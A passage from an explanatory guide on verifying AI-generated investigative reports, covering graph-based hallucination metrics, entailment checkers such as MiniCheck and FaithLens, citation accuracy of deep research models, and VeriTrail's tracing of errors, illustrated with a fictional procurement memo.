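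The researchers tested HalluGraph on questions about leases and court opinions, using correct answers and altered versions of them. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for the probes, was 0.94 for leases and 0.84 for court opinions. A model that judged the text directly scored 0.92 for leases and 0.69 for court opinions. Across the legal tests, EG alone scored 0.87, RP alone scored 0.65, and the two combined scored 0.89.

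The result of 0.65 is discouraging for anyone who needs to check links, although the test design may partly explain it. The researchers created false answers by replacing names, which EG is designed to detect, and by adding contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. They expect the method to detect a lease summary that swaps tenant and landlord, but they report no separate result for swapped roles.

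HalluGraph accepts matches with the user's question as well as with the documents. If someone asks how Norwell paid Calder through Orrin Consulting, Orrin counts as grounded because it is in the question, even if it isn't in the documents. A check of a report against its file should therefore leave out the question. Noël and colleagues call an answer "provably grounded" if its whole graph fits inside the reference graph, but such a match proves this only if the extraction was correct and nobody has mixed up two people with the same name.

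The method also needs fairly long texts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with texts averaging 85 words and six entities, its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. More than 70% of those texts produced empty or almost empty graphs. The Norwell memo, with five entities in four sentences, is about the same size.

Extracting links from both texts can also make checking less accurate. In *Graphing the Truth*, Agrawal (2025) extended GraphEval in this way to create GraphEval+, which matches each link in a summary with the most similar links from the source before judging it. On SummEval, GraphEval+ had a balanced accuracy of 53%, close to guessing, while the original GraphEval scored 71.5% and the judging model alone scored 66%. A simpler method that checked each sentence together with its neighbours scored 70% and took about 30 minutes, compared with eight hours for GraphEval+.

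Agrawal thinks the likely reason is that GraphEval+ counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. When one missing match is enough to flag a text, even small gaps in extraction can flag many correct texts. Suppose a program captures 90% of the links in a source and misses the others at random. A correct summary with seven links then has a 52% chance of having at least one unmatched link. The reader should therefore check an unmatched link against the source text instead of counting it as an error.

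KEA Explain compares the overall structure of two graphs, one from the text and one from the source or from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its balanced accuracy was 76.1% on SummEval and 71.1% on a second set of news summaries. Haskins and Adams chose a different threshold for each set to get the best result, so accuracy on new texts may be lower.

The program's explanations may be more useful than its score. It looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as one giving Paris as the capital of France and another giving Rome, so a reader can go straight to the relevant record. But such a pair is a contradiction only if the relation allows a single answer, as a country's capital normally does. A company can pay several consultants, so two triples that name different consultants may both be true.

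A more recent measure, the Relation Hallucination Index, shows why one score can mislead. Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, extract links from a news article, a human-written summary and an AI-generated summary. Six numbers describe how the three sets overlap:

RHI = 1 + (EF + PH) ÷ 2 − (OF + NH + LF + LH) ÷ 4.

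EF measures the links that all three texts share, and PH measures those that the two summaries share. OF covers links that the article and the AI summary share but the human summary omits. NH covers links found only in the AI summary, while LF and LH mainly reflect links that the AI summary omits. A higher index is supposed to mean a more faithful summary.

NH is the relevant part of the score for finding false links. OF lowers the score for links that the article supports but the human summary left out. A short but accurate summary also loses points for brevity. In one test, a model failed to produce usable summaries, and its output had no links in common with the other texts. It still scored 0.72, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for three working models. Rescaling widened the gap, but Katwe and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements of the links.

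Their extraction rules also show how a program can change a link before anyone compares it. The program usefully keeps the word "not" and identifies who acted in a passive sentence. But it drops reporting verbs, so "the auditor said that Norwell paid Calder" would become (Norwell, pay, Calder), which in an analytic report would present the auditor's statement as a fact.

### When the reference graph comes from a model

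If an organisation already has a graph of its documents, a language model may have produced it, so comparing a report with the graph may be a less reliable check than it seems. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft method in which a program splits the documents into chunks and a model lists the entities and relationships in each. The program combines the lists into one graph and groups closely connected entities. The model then summarises each group and uses the summaries to answer questions.

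The method is meant for broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are. Edge and colleagues found that it gave more comprehensive and varied answers than ordinary retrieval. They note that the relationships in the graph "may not be explicitly stated in the text", and they did not design the graph as a record of established facts.

In their own example, a short text about a fictional chip maker, NeoChip, reports that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016 and that its shares now trade publicly. From this, the model extracted the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". But the text doesn't say when the ownership ended, and a parent company can take a subsidiary public and keep most of the shares. The model inferred the end date, and the graph stores this relationship like any other.

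An extraction error can also reverse a fact. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which a program may store as a link stating that he did. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) attributes contradictions in such graphs to systems that process each passage without using information from the others.

Names cause both kinds of entity resolution error. *RAGU* (2026) reports that extracting everything in a single pass leaves duplicate entries for the same entity. *FG-RAG* (2025) merges all entities with identical names to keep the graph small and searches efficient, so different people who share a name become one entry. Edge and colleagues also matched names by exact spelling when they tested GraphRAG. They argue that GraphRAG copes well with duplicates because these usually end up in the same group. This grouping helps with false splits,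 but it doesn't separate two people whom the program has already merged.

Some graphs link entities without identifying how they are related. FastGraphRAG, Microsoft's faster version of GraphRAG, links any two entities that appear in the same unit of text. Such a link is a reasonable basis for opening the document, but "A paid B" and "A did not pay B" would produce the same link.

Comparing an AI-generated report with the graph it was written from won't reveal errors in the graph. Each link in a reference graph therefore needs a pointer to its source passage, and the final check has to compare the report with that passage. Counting how often a link appears can't replace this check. GraphRAG gives more weight to relationships that it extracts repeatedly, so a false statement copied into ten documents can receive more weight than a true one in a single contract.

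### The links in the Norwell memo

The Norwell memo names five entities: Dana Reyes, Norwell Freight, Calder Holdings, the city procurement office and Orrin Consulting. All except Orrin appear in the records. Splitting the payment through Orrin into its two steps gives seven links:

| Link in the memo | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calder has a controlling share of Norwell | R14: Calder owns 60% | Recorded |
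| Reyes controls Calder | R22: D. Reyes, born 1961, is Calder's director | Different relation |
| Reyes works in city procurement | R37: Dana Reyes, born 1984, works there | Recorded |
| Reyes approved Norwell contracts | R38 and R39: she signed two | Recorded |
| Norwell paid Calder | R51: it paid Calder directly | Recorded |
| Norwell paid Orrin | Nothing | Absent |
| Orrin paid Calder | Nothing | Absent |

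"Recorded" here refers only to the relationship, so the fourth link passes even though the memo's count of three contracts does not match the records.

HalluGraph's formulas give an EG of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, and an RP of 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. With α at 0.7, the combined score is 0.73. The comparison correctly flags Orrin and the word "controls", but it misses the memo's most serious error.

Claim C2, that Reyes controls Calder, is unsupported. R22 shows only that a D. Reyes is Calder's director and contains nothing about shares or voting rights. The ledger entry should read "D. Reyes, born 1961, is Calder's director".

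The records contradict claim C5, that the director and the procurement officer are one person, because they give different birth years, 1961 and 1984. One of the records could contain a typing error, and a full date of birth from another source would help to rule that out. Until someone finds evidence of an error, the file describes two people. Without C5, no record shows that the official who signed the contracts had an interest in Calder.

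A comparison by name misses this because "Dana Reyes" is in the file and "D. Reyes" looks like a shorter form of it. If an editor changed "controls" to "is director of", a program that accepts initials would match that link too. RP would rise to 5 ÷ 7 and the combined score to 0.77, even though the false merger remained. A program that requires identical spelling would reject the link, but only because R22 uses an initial. If R22 listed the first name as Dana, that program would also accept the link.

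### Chains of links and how to draw them

The memo's conclusion depends on all five claims from C1 to C5. Suppose that each claim in such a chain has a 95% chance of being right and that the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Nearly one chain in four would therefore contain an error, even though each claim looks reliable by itself. With ten claims, the chance that all are right falls to 0.60. For a chain of five claims to be 95% reliable, each claim would need to be about 99% reliable.

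Errors in a real report are seldom independent, because one false merger can affect several claims. If each of the five claims is still 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right ranges from 75%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the errors always occur together.

Investigators often present such chains as a link chart, which shows people and organisations as points and their relationships as lines. A chart can make a weak chain look strong, because a line based on a signed contract looks the same as one based on a guess. Recorded links should therefore be solid lines and inferred links dashed lines. Each line should have an arrow if direction matters, and a label giving the exact relation, the period if known, and the number of the record or, for a dashed line, the records behind the inference. If two names only occur in the same document, the label should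 be "named together" rather than "associated with".

Colour can help if readers know what it represents. Agrawal's display connects each AI-generated claim to the most similar statements in the source and marks the claim green, orange or red according to a reliability score. A program calculates that score, so a green claim may still be an inference. Line thickness can mislead in the same way if it represents the number of mentions.

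Each person's point on the diagram should show an identifier beside the name. If two people might be the same person, they should appear as separate points joined by a dashed line marked "same person?". In the Norwell memo, Reyes, Calder and Norwell form a closed loop, which makes the arrangement look like a conflict of interest. When "D. Reyes, born 1961" and "Dana Reyes, born 1984" are separate points, the loop becomes a chain with a different Reyes at each end.

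## Judging whether a record supports a claim

A claim can name real people and describe a link that appears in the file, yet still go beyond what its record supports, for example by reporting three contracts when the record shows two. To catch this, someone has to compare the claim with the record and judge whether the record supports it. Programs can now do much of this reading. Researchers score them against human verdicts, so this section starts with how a person decides.

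### How a reader decides

The reader follows the pointer in the ledger to the passage. If the passage is about something else, the reader should search the file before rejecting the claim, because the system may have cited the wrong record for a claim that another record supports.

The reader then reads enough of the surrounding text to be sure what the passage means. For an invoice, that is the whole page. For a contract, it may include the definitions at the front and any later amendment. Even an exact quotation can mislead without its context. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested extracts that two open-source research systems had copied word for word from web pages. A judging model found that the full page did not support 3.8% of the extracts from one system and 6.4% from the other.

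Next the reader compares each part of the claim with the record: who did what, to whom, how often, when, under what conditions and according to whom. If any part goes beyond the record, the record does not support the claim as worded.

A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is "supported" if the records confirm every part of it without added assumptions. It is "not supported" if the records contradict part of it or contain nothing on that part. It is "inconclusive" if the reader cannot tell because a scan is illegible, the wording allows two readings or two records disagree.

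Researchers define these categories differently. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses "inconclusive" for any claim that the sources neither support nor refute. That suits a search of the scientific literature, where the missing evidence may exist somewhere. The Norwell memo's author had only 120 records to work from, so any claim those records don't address is not supported.

The memo's claim C1 is that Calder Holdings has a controlling share of Norwell Freight, and R14 records that Calder owns 60%. A controlling share normally means more than half, so R14 is enough to support the claim. A very strict reader might ask whether all the shares carry votes, but nothing in the file suggests that any don't.

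Claim C4 is that Reyes approved three Norwell contracts in 2023. R38 and R39 each show that Reyes signed one Norwell contract that year, but no record shows a third. The verdict is "not supported", with a note that the claim would pass if "three" were changed to "two". The correction should also replace "approved" with "signed", the word in the records, because in some offices one official approves a contract and another signs it.

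R51 supports claim C6, that Norwell paid Calder. The record's further detail, that the payment was direct, makes no difference to C6.

Most mismatches between claims and records concern one of five things. Only the first example below comes from the Norwell file.

| What differs | In the record | In the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Reyes signed two contracts | Reyes approved three contracts |
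| Date | Calder owned 60% of Norwell in 2021 | Calder owned 60% of Norwell in 2023 |
| Scope | One Norwell depot failed an inspection | Norwell's depots failed their inspections |
| Certainty | An auditor suspects a duplicate payment | Norwell paid twice |
| Who said it | A competitor alleges that Norwell underpays drivers | Norwell underpays drivers |

The last two are easy to miss because every name and number in the claim may match the record.

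### Programs that judge support

One kind of checker is a small model trained only for this task. It receives a record *d* and a claim *c* and computes

*p* = probability that *d* supports *c*.

An entailment model estimates the probability that a claim follows from the text of a record. If the probability is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the program flags the claim. When there are several records, the checker in *MiniCheck* tests the claim against each one and keeps the highest score.

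That rule can reject a correct claim. If the memo said that Reyes signed two contracts, R38 would support one and R39 the other, but neither record alone would support "two". Giving the program both records as one text fixes this.

The other kind of checker is a general language model that receives the record, the claim and instructions for judging it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), for example, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are told to give a reason and the exact words that the source does not support, or "none". This makes a verdict easier to review because a reader can go straight to the disputed words.

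Worked examples in the instructions also help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models nine solved cases before the real ones, and 11 judged more accurately. The examples probably help because a short instruction can't cover all the borderline cases.

### How MiniCheck learned to check

Training an entailment model takes thousands of correctly labelled claims. Few existed in 2024, so MiniCheck used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to help make them.

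One procedure started with a human-written claim. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that prove the fact only when combined. For "Norwell paid Calder in March", these might be "Norwell settled invoice 118 in March" and "Invoice 118 came from Calder". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other versions that each left one sentence out. The version without the sentence about who sent the invoice is very similar but doesn't support the claim. Training on such pairs teaches a model to look for every piece of evidence instead of a general resemblance between the document and the claim.

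The other procedure started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence. A program then deleted the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported.

Together these procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing collection. Their best model had 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy on a test of ten datasets was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

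### Scores on a shared benchmark

The MiniCheck researchers published their test as LLM-AggreFact, and many later papers use it. It now combines 11 datasets in which human annotators judged whether a document supports a claim. Language models wrote most of the claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters.

In December 2025, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared newer models on these 11 datasets and a twelfth, whose claims require several steps of reasoning. Some of their scores, out of 100, were:

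| Model | Average | Lowest and highest dataset score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 to 86.9 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 to 92.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | 73.6 to 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 73.6 to 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 84.4 | 76.8 to 92.1 |

FaithLens's creators report that their model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat both o3 and the newer GPT-5.2. FaithLens also explains its verdicts. During training, it earned a reward when its explanation led a weaker model to the correct verdict. This favours clear explanations, but they may not describe how FaithLens reached its verdict. Developers have released several generations of models since, so checkers can probably score higher today.

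The scores measure only part of the work of checking a claim. The test supplies the right document, so it doesn't measure whether a checker can find the passage in a file of 120 records. It also treats the document as true, even if it is unreliable. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* adds that the test doesn't cover facts a model recalls from its training.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. A checker with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate scores 85%. So does one with 95% recall and a 25% false alarm rate, which raises two and a half times as many false alarms.

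Some of the labels are wrong too. Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 examples from 14 test collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, after discarding many whose statements were too unclear to verify. They still found that 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

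Seo and colleagues' clean-up may have favoured the large models. People reviewed an example only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its label and three judging models had approved the reasoning. If the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, nobody reviewed the example. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models stayed in.

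### Where checkers go wrong

Claims are harder to check against long documents because the evidence for one claim may be spread across them. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on claims from research reports. One of them, SAFE, which judges claims from short search results, accepted only 41% of the supported claims. It tended to reject a claim when no single result confirmed it.

GPT-Researcher, an agent that reads more widely, made the opposite mistake. It accepted 99% of the supported claims but, judging from the published figures, caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent treating sources on the right topic as if they supported the details. Their own checker, which looks in each document for answers to specific questions, did better on both measures.

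Implied support is hard to judge, even for people. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the document refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A reader who follows football would accept the claim, but another might not. Elsewhere, a claim gives a person's full name where the document has only part of it, as with "D. Reyes" in R22. When two people independently reviewed the disputed examples, their first answers agreed on only 52% of them.

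When a record only implies support for a claim, the checker can write down the missing step. Most readers would accept the step "More than half is a controlling share." The step "D. Reyes is Dana Reyes" needs its own row in the ledger, where it is listed as C5.

Shared errors arise when the writer and the judge are the same model or similar ones. A model that wrote a false statement because it seemed plausible may accept it for the same reason when judging it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an early case in which the developers of the chemistry system ChemCrow found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) finds that models that invent less also tend to be better at locating inventions, and suggests that both tasks draw on the same factual knowledge.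 If so, a gap in a model's knowledge could lead it to make an error and also prevent it from detecting that error.

A second checker adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of bad claims. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad claims get past both. If they always miss the same claims, 20% still get through. It therefore makes sense to use a second checker from a different developer and to show it only the claim and the record, without the writer's argument.

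### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well a whole report cites its sources:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations.

Citation recall describes a report, and has nothing to do with a checker's recall.

Suppose the Norwell memo had cited records for its six factual claims:

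| Claim | Citations | Do they fully support it? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, controlling share | R14 | Yes |
| C2, Reyes controls Calder | R22 | No |
| C3, Reyes's job | R37 | Yes |
| C4, three contracts | R38, R39 | No |
| C6, payment | R51 | Yes |
| C7, through Orrin | R51 | No |

Three of the six claims have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Citation precision depends on whether partial support counts, because R38 and R39 each support part of C4. Precision is 71% (five of seven citations) if it counts and 43% (three of seven) if it doesn't. Comparing published figures requires knowing which rule the researchers used.

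Neither measure covers evidence that the report omits, so every citation can pass even when the file as a whole supports the opposite conclusion.

### How well deep research systems cite

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, published the broadest recent comparison in May 2026. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in answer to research questions. For each cited page, a program tested whether the link worked. A judging model then decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts. Some of the results were:

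| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will nearly always find a relevant page, but relevance is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below its predecessor.

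The last column resembles citation precision because it scores each pair of claim and citation separately. It probably understates how much of these reports has support. If two pages each confirm half of a sentence, both pairs fail. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

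Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could search or use other tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still generally worked, and the sources were still generally on topic. They attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but they tested only two models. The average decline they report as "42%" is 42 percentage points.

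Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems in August 2026. In each, one component writes the final report from notes that other components have prepared. The share of sampled sentences with no inventions or citation errors was 83% in MS-Agent, 69% in Nvidia's AI-Q and only 8% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The researchers compared each sentence with the notes, so mistakes already in the notes did not count. They used GPT-5 mini to judge the sentences, and its labels matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

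*DeepFact* found that 27% of the claims it examined from real reports were unsupported, excluding errors the researchers had planted. The reports came from OpenAI's and Google's 2025 research agents and an open-source system. The researchers chose important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

### What a flag is worth

A checker's precision falls when a smaller share of a report's claims are unsupported, as the example of 1,000 claims showed. That share also affects how many unsupported claims the checker misses. Suppose 20 of a report's 200 claims are unsupported, and a checker has 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It flags 16 of the 20 unsupported claims and 18 of the 180 supported ones, 34 in all. It passes the other 166 claims, four of which are unsupported.

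In general, if *b* is the share of bad claims, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *rb* ÷ [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

share of bad claims among those passed = (1 − *r*)*b* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)].

In the example, precision is 47%, so a person has to read 34 flagged claims to find 16 errors. The check cuts the error rate from 10% among all claims to 2.4% among those it passes. If 27% of the claims were bad, as in *DeepFact*, precision would rise to 75%, but the checker would miss about 11 bad claims instead of four.

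These rates are realistic for a good checker. The scores Huang and colleagues report for their own checker, running on GPT-5, imply a recall of about 80% and a false alarm rate of 8%.

Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. A higher threshold demands a higher probability of support, so the program flags more claims. With made-up but plausible rates, the same report might give:

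| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Claims flagged | Bad claims among them | Bad claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 5% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 34 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 25% | 64 | 19 | 1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 catches three more errors and means reading 30 more claims. The extra reading is worthwhile for a report that could ruin someone's reputation, but not for a routine summary.

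In practice the threshold may have less effect than this. The MiniCheck paper reports that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes in the threshold reclassify few claims. A judging model that returns only a verdict has no threshold, but one can still make it stricter by telling it to reject doubtful cases, or by asking it several times and flagging any claim it rejects at least once.

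### When experts are the standard

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which claims are bad, and that usually means trusting human annotators. *DeepFact*, from March 2026, tested how far they can be trusted. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote research questions in their own specialty, had AI systems answer them in long reports, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about verifying.

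The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those the specialists had to judge. They had planted an error in 120 of these, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working without help, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Most of those claims were errors, so the figure mainly reflects how many planted errors the specialists accepted, not how accurate they are on ordinary claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 53% of the errors, if they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, and 73%, if they got all 23 wrong.

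The specialists then reviewed their verdicts in three rounds. In each round, they saw the verdict and reasoning of a stronger AI checker and decided whether to change their own verdict. The researchers told them that both the specialists and the checkers made mistakes. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The figures for how verdicts changed after a single audit show how this worked:

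| Expert at first | AI checker | Expert afterwards | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Both wrong | Both wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts alone were right on 61% of the claims and the checker alone on 73%. After seeing the checker's reasoning, the experts reached 80%. Experts who were right when the checker was wrong kept their verdict about five times in six. But when both were wrong, no expert found the error, because the checker's agreement gave them no reason to look again.

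The study had no group that reviewed its verdicts without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the claims. The final labels may also favour the researchers' own checker, because it proposed many of the revisions before they scored it against those labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a benchmark to the checkers involved, and they plan further expert reviews to correct this.

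The same caution applies to their results on older test collections. On one set of scientific claims, their checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after they re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but reviewing only disagreements can hardly lower a checker's score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

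Verdicts from one person working alone are therefore a weak standard. A perfect checker would have appeared wrong on 39% of the hidden claims if it had been scored against the specialists' unaided verdicts. A ledger should give a short reason for every verdict, whether from a person or a program, so that someone else can challenge it. The reviewer should also recheck some of the claims on which person and program agree.

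## Tracing a claim back through the steps that produced it

A verdict of "not supported" doesn't show how the error got into the report. In the Norwell memo, the records don't support C5, which says that Calder's director and the procurement officer are the same person, or C7, which says that the payment went through Orrin Consulting. If the system confused the two people while sorting the records, every other report based on the same sorted material may repeat the mistake. If it made up Orrin while writing the memo, deleting one phrase is enough to fix the error.

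Many systems work in several steps. A case file may be too long for a model to read at once, so the model summarises pieces of it and then summarises the summaries. A final check compares the last text with the original records but does not check the summaries in between.

### Why later checks find less

Errors can also become harder to find as they pass from one text to the next. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four AI agents for financial analysis in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. They altered 346 numbers in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's text but only 50.9% in the last agent's. A program that compared the numbers with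 the correct figures caught 91.9% in the first text and 67.1% in the last. A sentence about "cost headwinds" is much harder to check against a filing than a cost figure is.

Part of this decline may have happened simply because some of the altered numbers dropped out of the text. In another test, on a different model and without any checks, 96.8% of the altered numbers were present after the first step and 60.7% at the end.

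When a program checked the numbers after each agent and passed corrections on to the next, 16.2% of the errors reached the final text. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. With a single check at the end, 58.4% of the errors remained, but that check had no way to correct what it found, so the figure is weak evidence of how many errors it detected.

### The process as a graph

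To trace a claim, someone needs to know which texts the system used to write which others. Metropolitansky and Larson represent this as a directed graph. Each node is a source passage, an intermediate text or the final report. An arrow runs from text *u* to text *v* if the system gave the model *u* as input for writing *v*. If a model summarises five passages in one step, the graph has six nodes and five arrows.

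The inputs of a text *v* are therefore

src(*v*) = all texts *u* with an arrow from *u* to *v*.

Source passages have no inputs, and the final report is not an input to anything. The graph can't contain a loop, because a revised draft counts as a new text. Each text also has a stage, which shows how far along in the process it is.

GraphRAG, for example, has six stages of text: source passages, entities and relationships, combined descriptions of items found more than once, summaries of groups of entities, partial answers, and the final answer.

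### How VeriTrail follows a claim

VeriTrail, the Microsoft Research method that *VeriTrail* describes, starts from a completed graph and the claims that Claimify has extracted from the final text. It works backwards through the graph, one claim at a time:

1. A model splits the claim into parts, which guide the search for evidence.
2. A program divides the inputs of the final text into sentences and gives each one an identifier. The model returns the identifiers of sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. As with the identifier filter for citations, the program discards any that match nothing.
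3. The model judges the whole claim as "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If it found no evidence, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported".
4. VeriTrail moves one step back. After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it checks only the inputs of the texts that yielded evidence. After "not fully supported", it checks the inputs of all the texts it has just examined, in case it overlooked something.
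5. It repeats the search and the verdict until it has reached the source passages, or until it has given *q* "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The user chooses *q*.

The model also summarises the sentences it selects. For intermediate texts, the verdict relies on this summary, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" may be unclear by itself. For source passages, the model reads the full passage.

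If a claim passes, the selected sentences form a trace back to the sources. In a post on Microsoft's website, Metropolitansky and Larson follow a claim through four rounds. The claim is about American efforts to lower the cost of diabetes supplies, and the trace ends at a quotation in a news article about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices.

If a claim fails, VeriTrail looks for the last round in which the verdict was "fully supported". The text found in that round supports the claim, but the inputs to that text don't, so the model probably introduced the error when it wrote that text. If every verdict was "not fully supported", VeriTrail attributes the error to the final text. If some verdicts were "inconclusive" and none was "fully supported", it can't identify a stage.

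The post also traces a failed claim, that problems repairing electric vehicle batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. One of the inputs to the final answer said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. One step further back, the closest sentence said that these problems influence China's electric vehicle market. With *q* set to 2, these two failures end the search, and VeriTrail attributes the error to the final answer.

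Such a trace shows how a claim could have developed, which may differ from how it did, because the arrows record which inputs the model received but not whether it used them. A model may write a claim from memory that one of its inputs happens to support, as with the post-rationalised citations described earlier.

### Tracing the two errors in the Norwell memo

Suppose that the AI system wrote the Norwell memo in three stages. It first wrote a note on each of the 120 records. It then merged notes that shared a name, and finally it wrote the memo from the merged notes. These are the texts that matter for C5 and C7:

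| Stage | Text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Source | R22 | Calder's director is D. Reyes, born 1961. |
| Source | R37 | Dana Reyes, born 1984, works in city procurement. |
| First | Notes on R22 and R37 | The same facts, including the birth years |
| Second | Merged note on Reyes | Dana Reyes is Calder's director and works in city procurement. |
| Second | Merged note on Norwell | Calder owns 60% of Norwell. Norwell paid Calder directly. |
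| Third | Memo | Norwell paid Calder through Orrin Consulting. |

Working backwards from the memo with *q* set to 3 gives these verdicts:

| Round | Texts checked | C5, one Reyes | C7, through Orrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merged notes | Fully supported | Not fully supported |
| 2 | Notes on single records | Not fully supported | Not fully supported |
| 3 | Records | Not fully supported | Not fully supported |

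The merged note on Reyes supports C5, but the notes it combines describe people born 23 years apart. The false merger therefore happened at the second stage. No text before the memo mentions Orrin, so C7 arose at the third stage. With *q* set to 1, the search would end earlier but identify the same stages.

An editor can correct C7 by deleting "through Orrin Consulting" from the memo. Correcting C5 requires changing the rule that merges notes by name alone, then rechecking every merged note, including those the memo didn't use. VeriTrail would not have traced C5 unless somebody had added it to the list of claims.

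A trace finds the first text that contains an error, but the cause may be in an earlier stage. If the notes on single records had left out the birth years, the system would have had no sign that the notes it was merging described two different people. A careful trace would still point to the second stage, where the two people were first treated as one, although the omission in the first stage led to the error.

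### How well VeriTrail detects errors

Metropolitansky and Larson found no existing collection that included all the intermediate texts, so they put together two to test VeriTrail. The first contains 734 claims from AI-written summaries of 22 books, which averaged about 118,000 tokens. The second contains 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. Human annotators judged 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims unsupported.

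The competing methods compared claims directly with the sources. Three of them were entailment models. The retrieval method searched for the 15 passages most similar to the claim and gave them to GPT-4o, the model that VeriTrail used. The other two methods gave a model with a large input limit the whole book or as many of the articles as would fit. In this table, "caught" means recall:

| Method | Books: caught | Books: precision | News: caught | News: precision |
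|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieval | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
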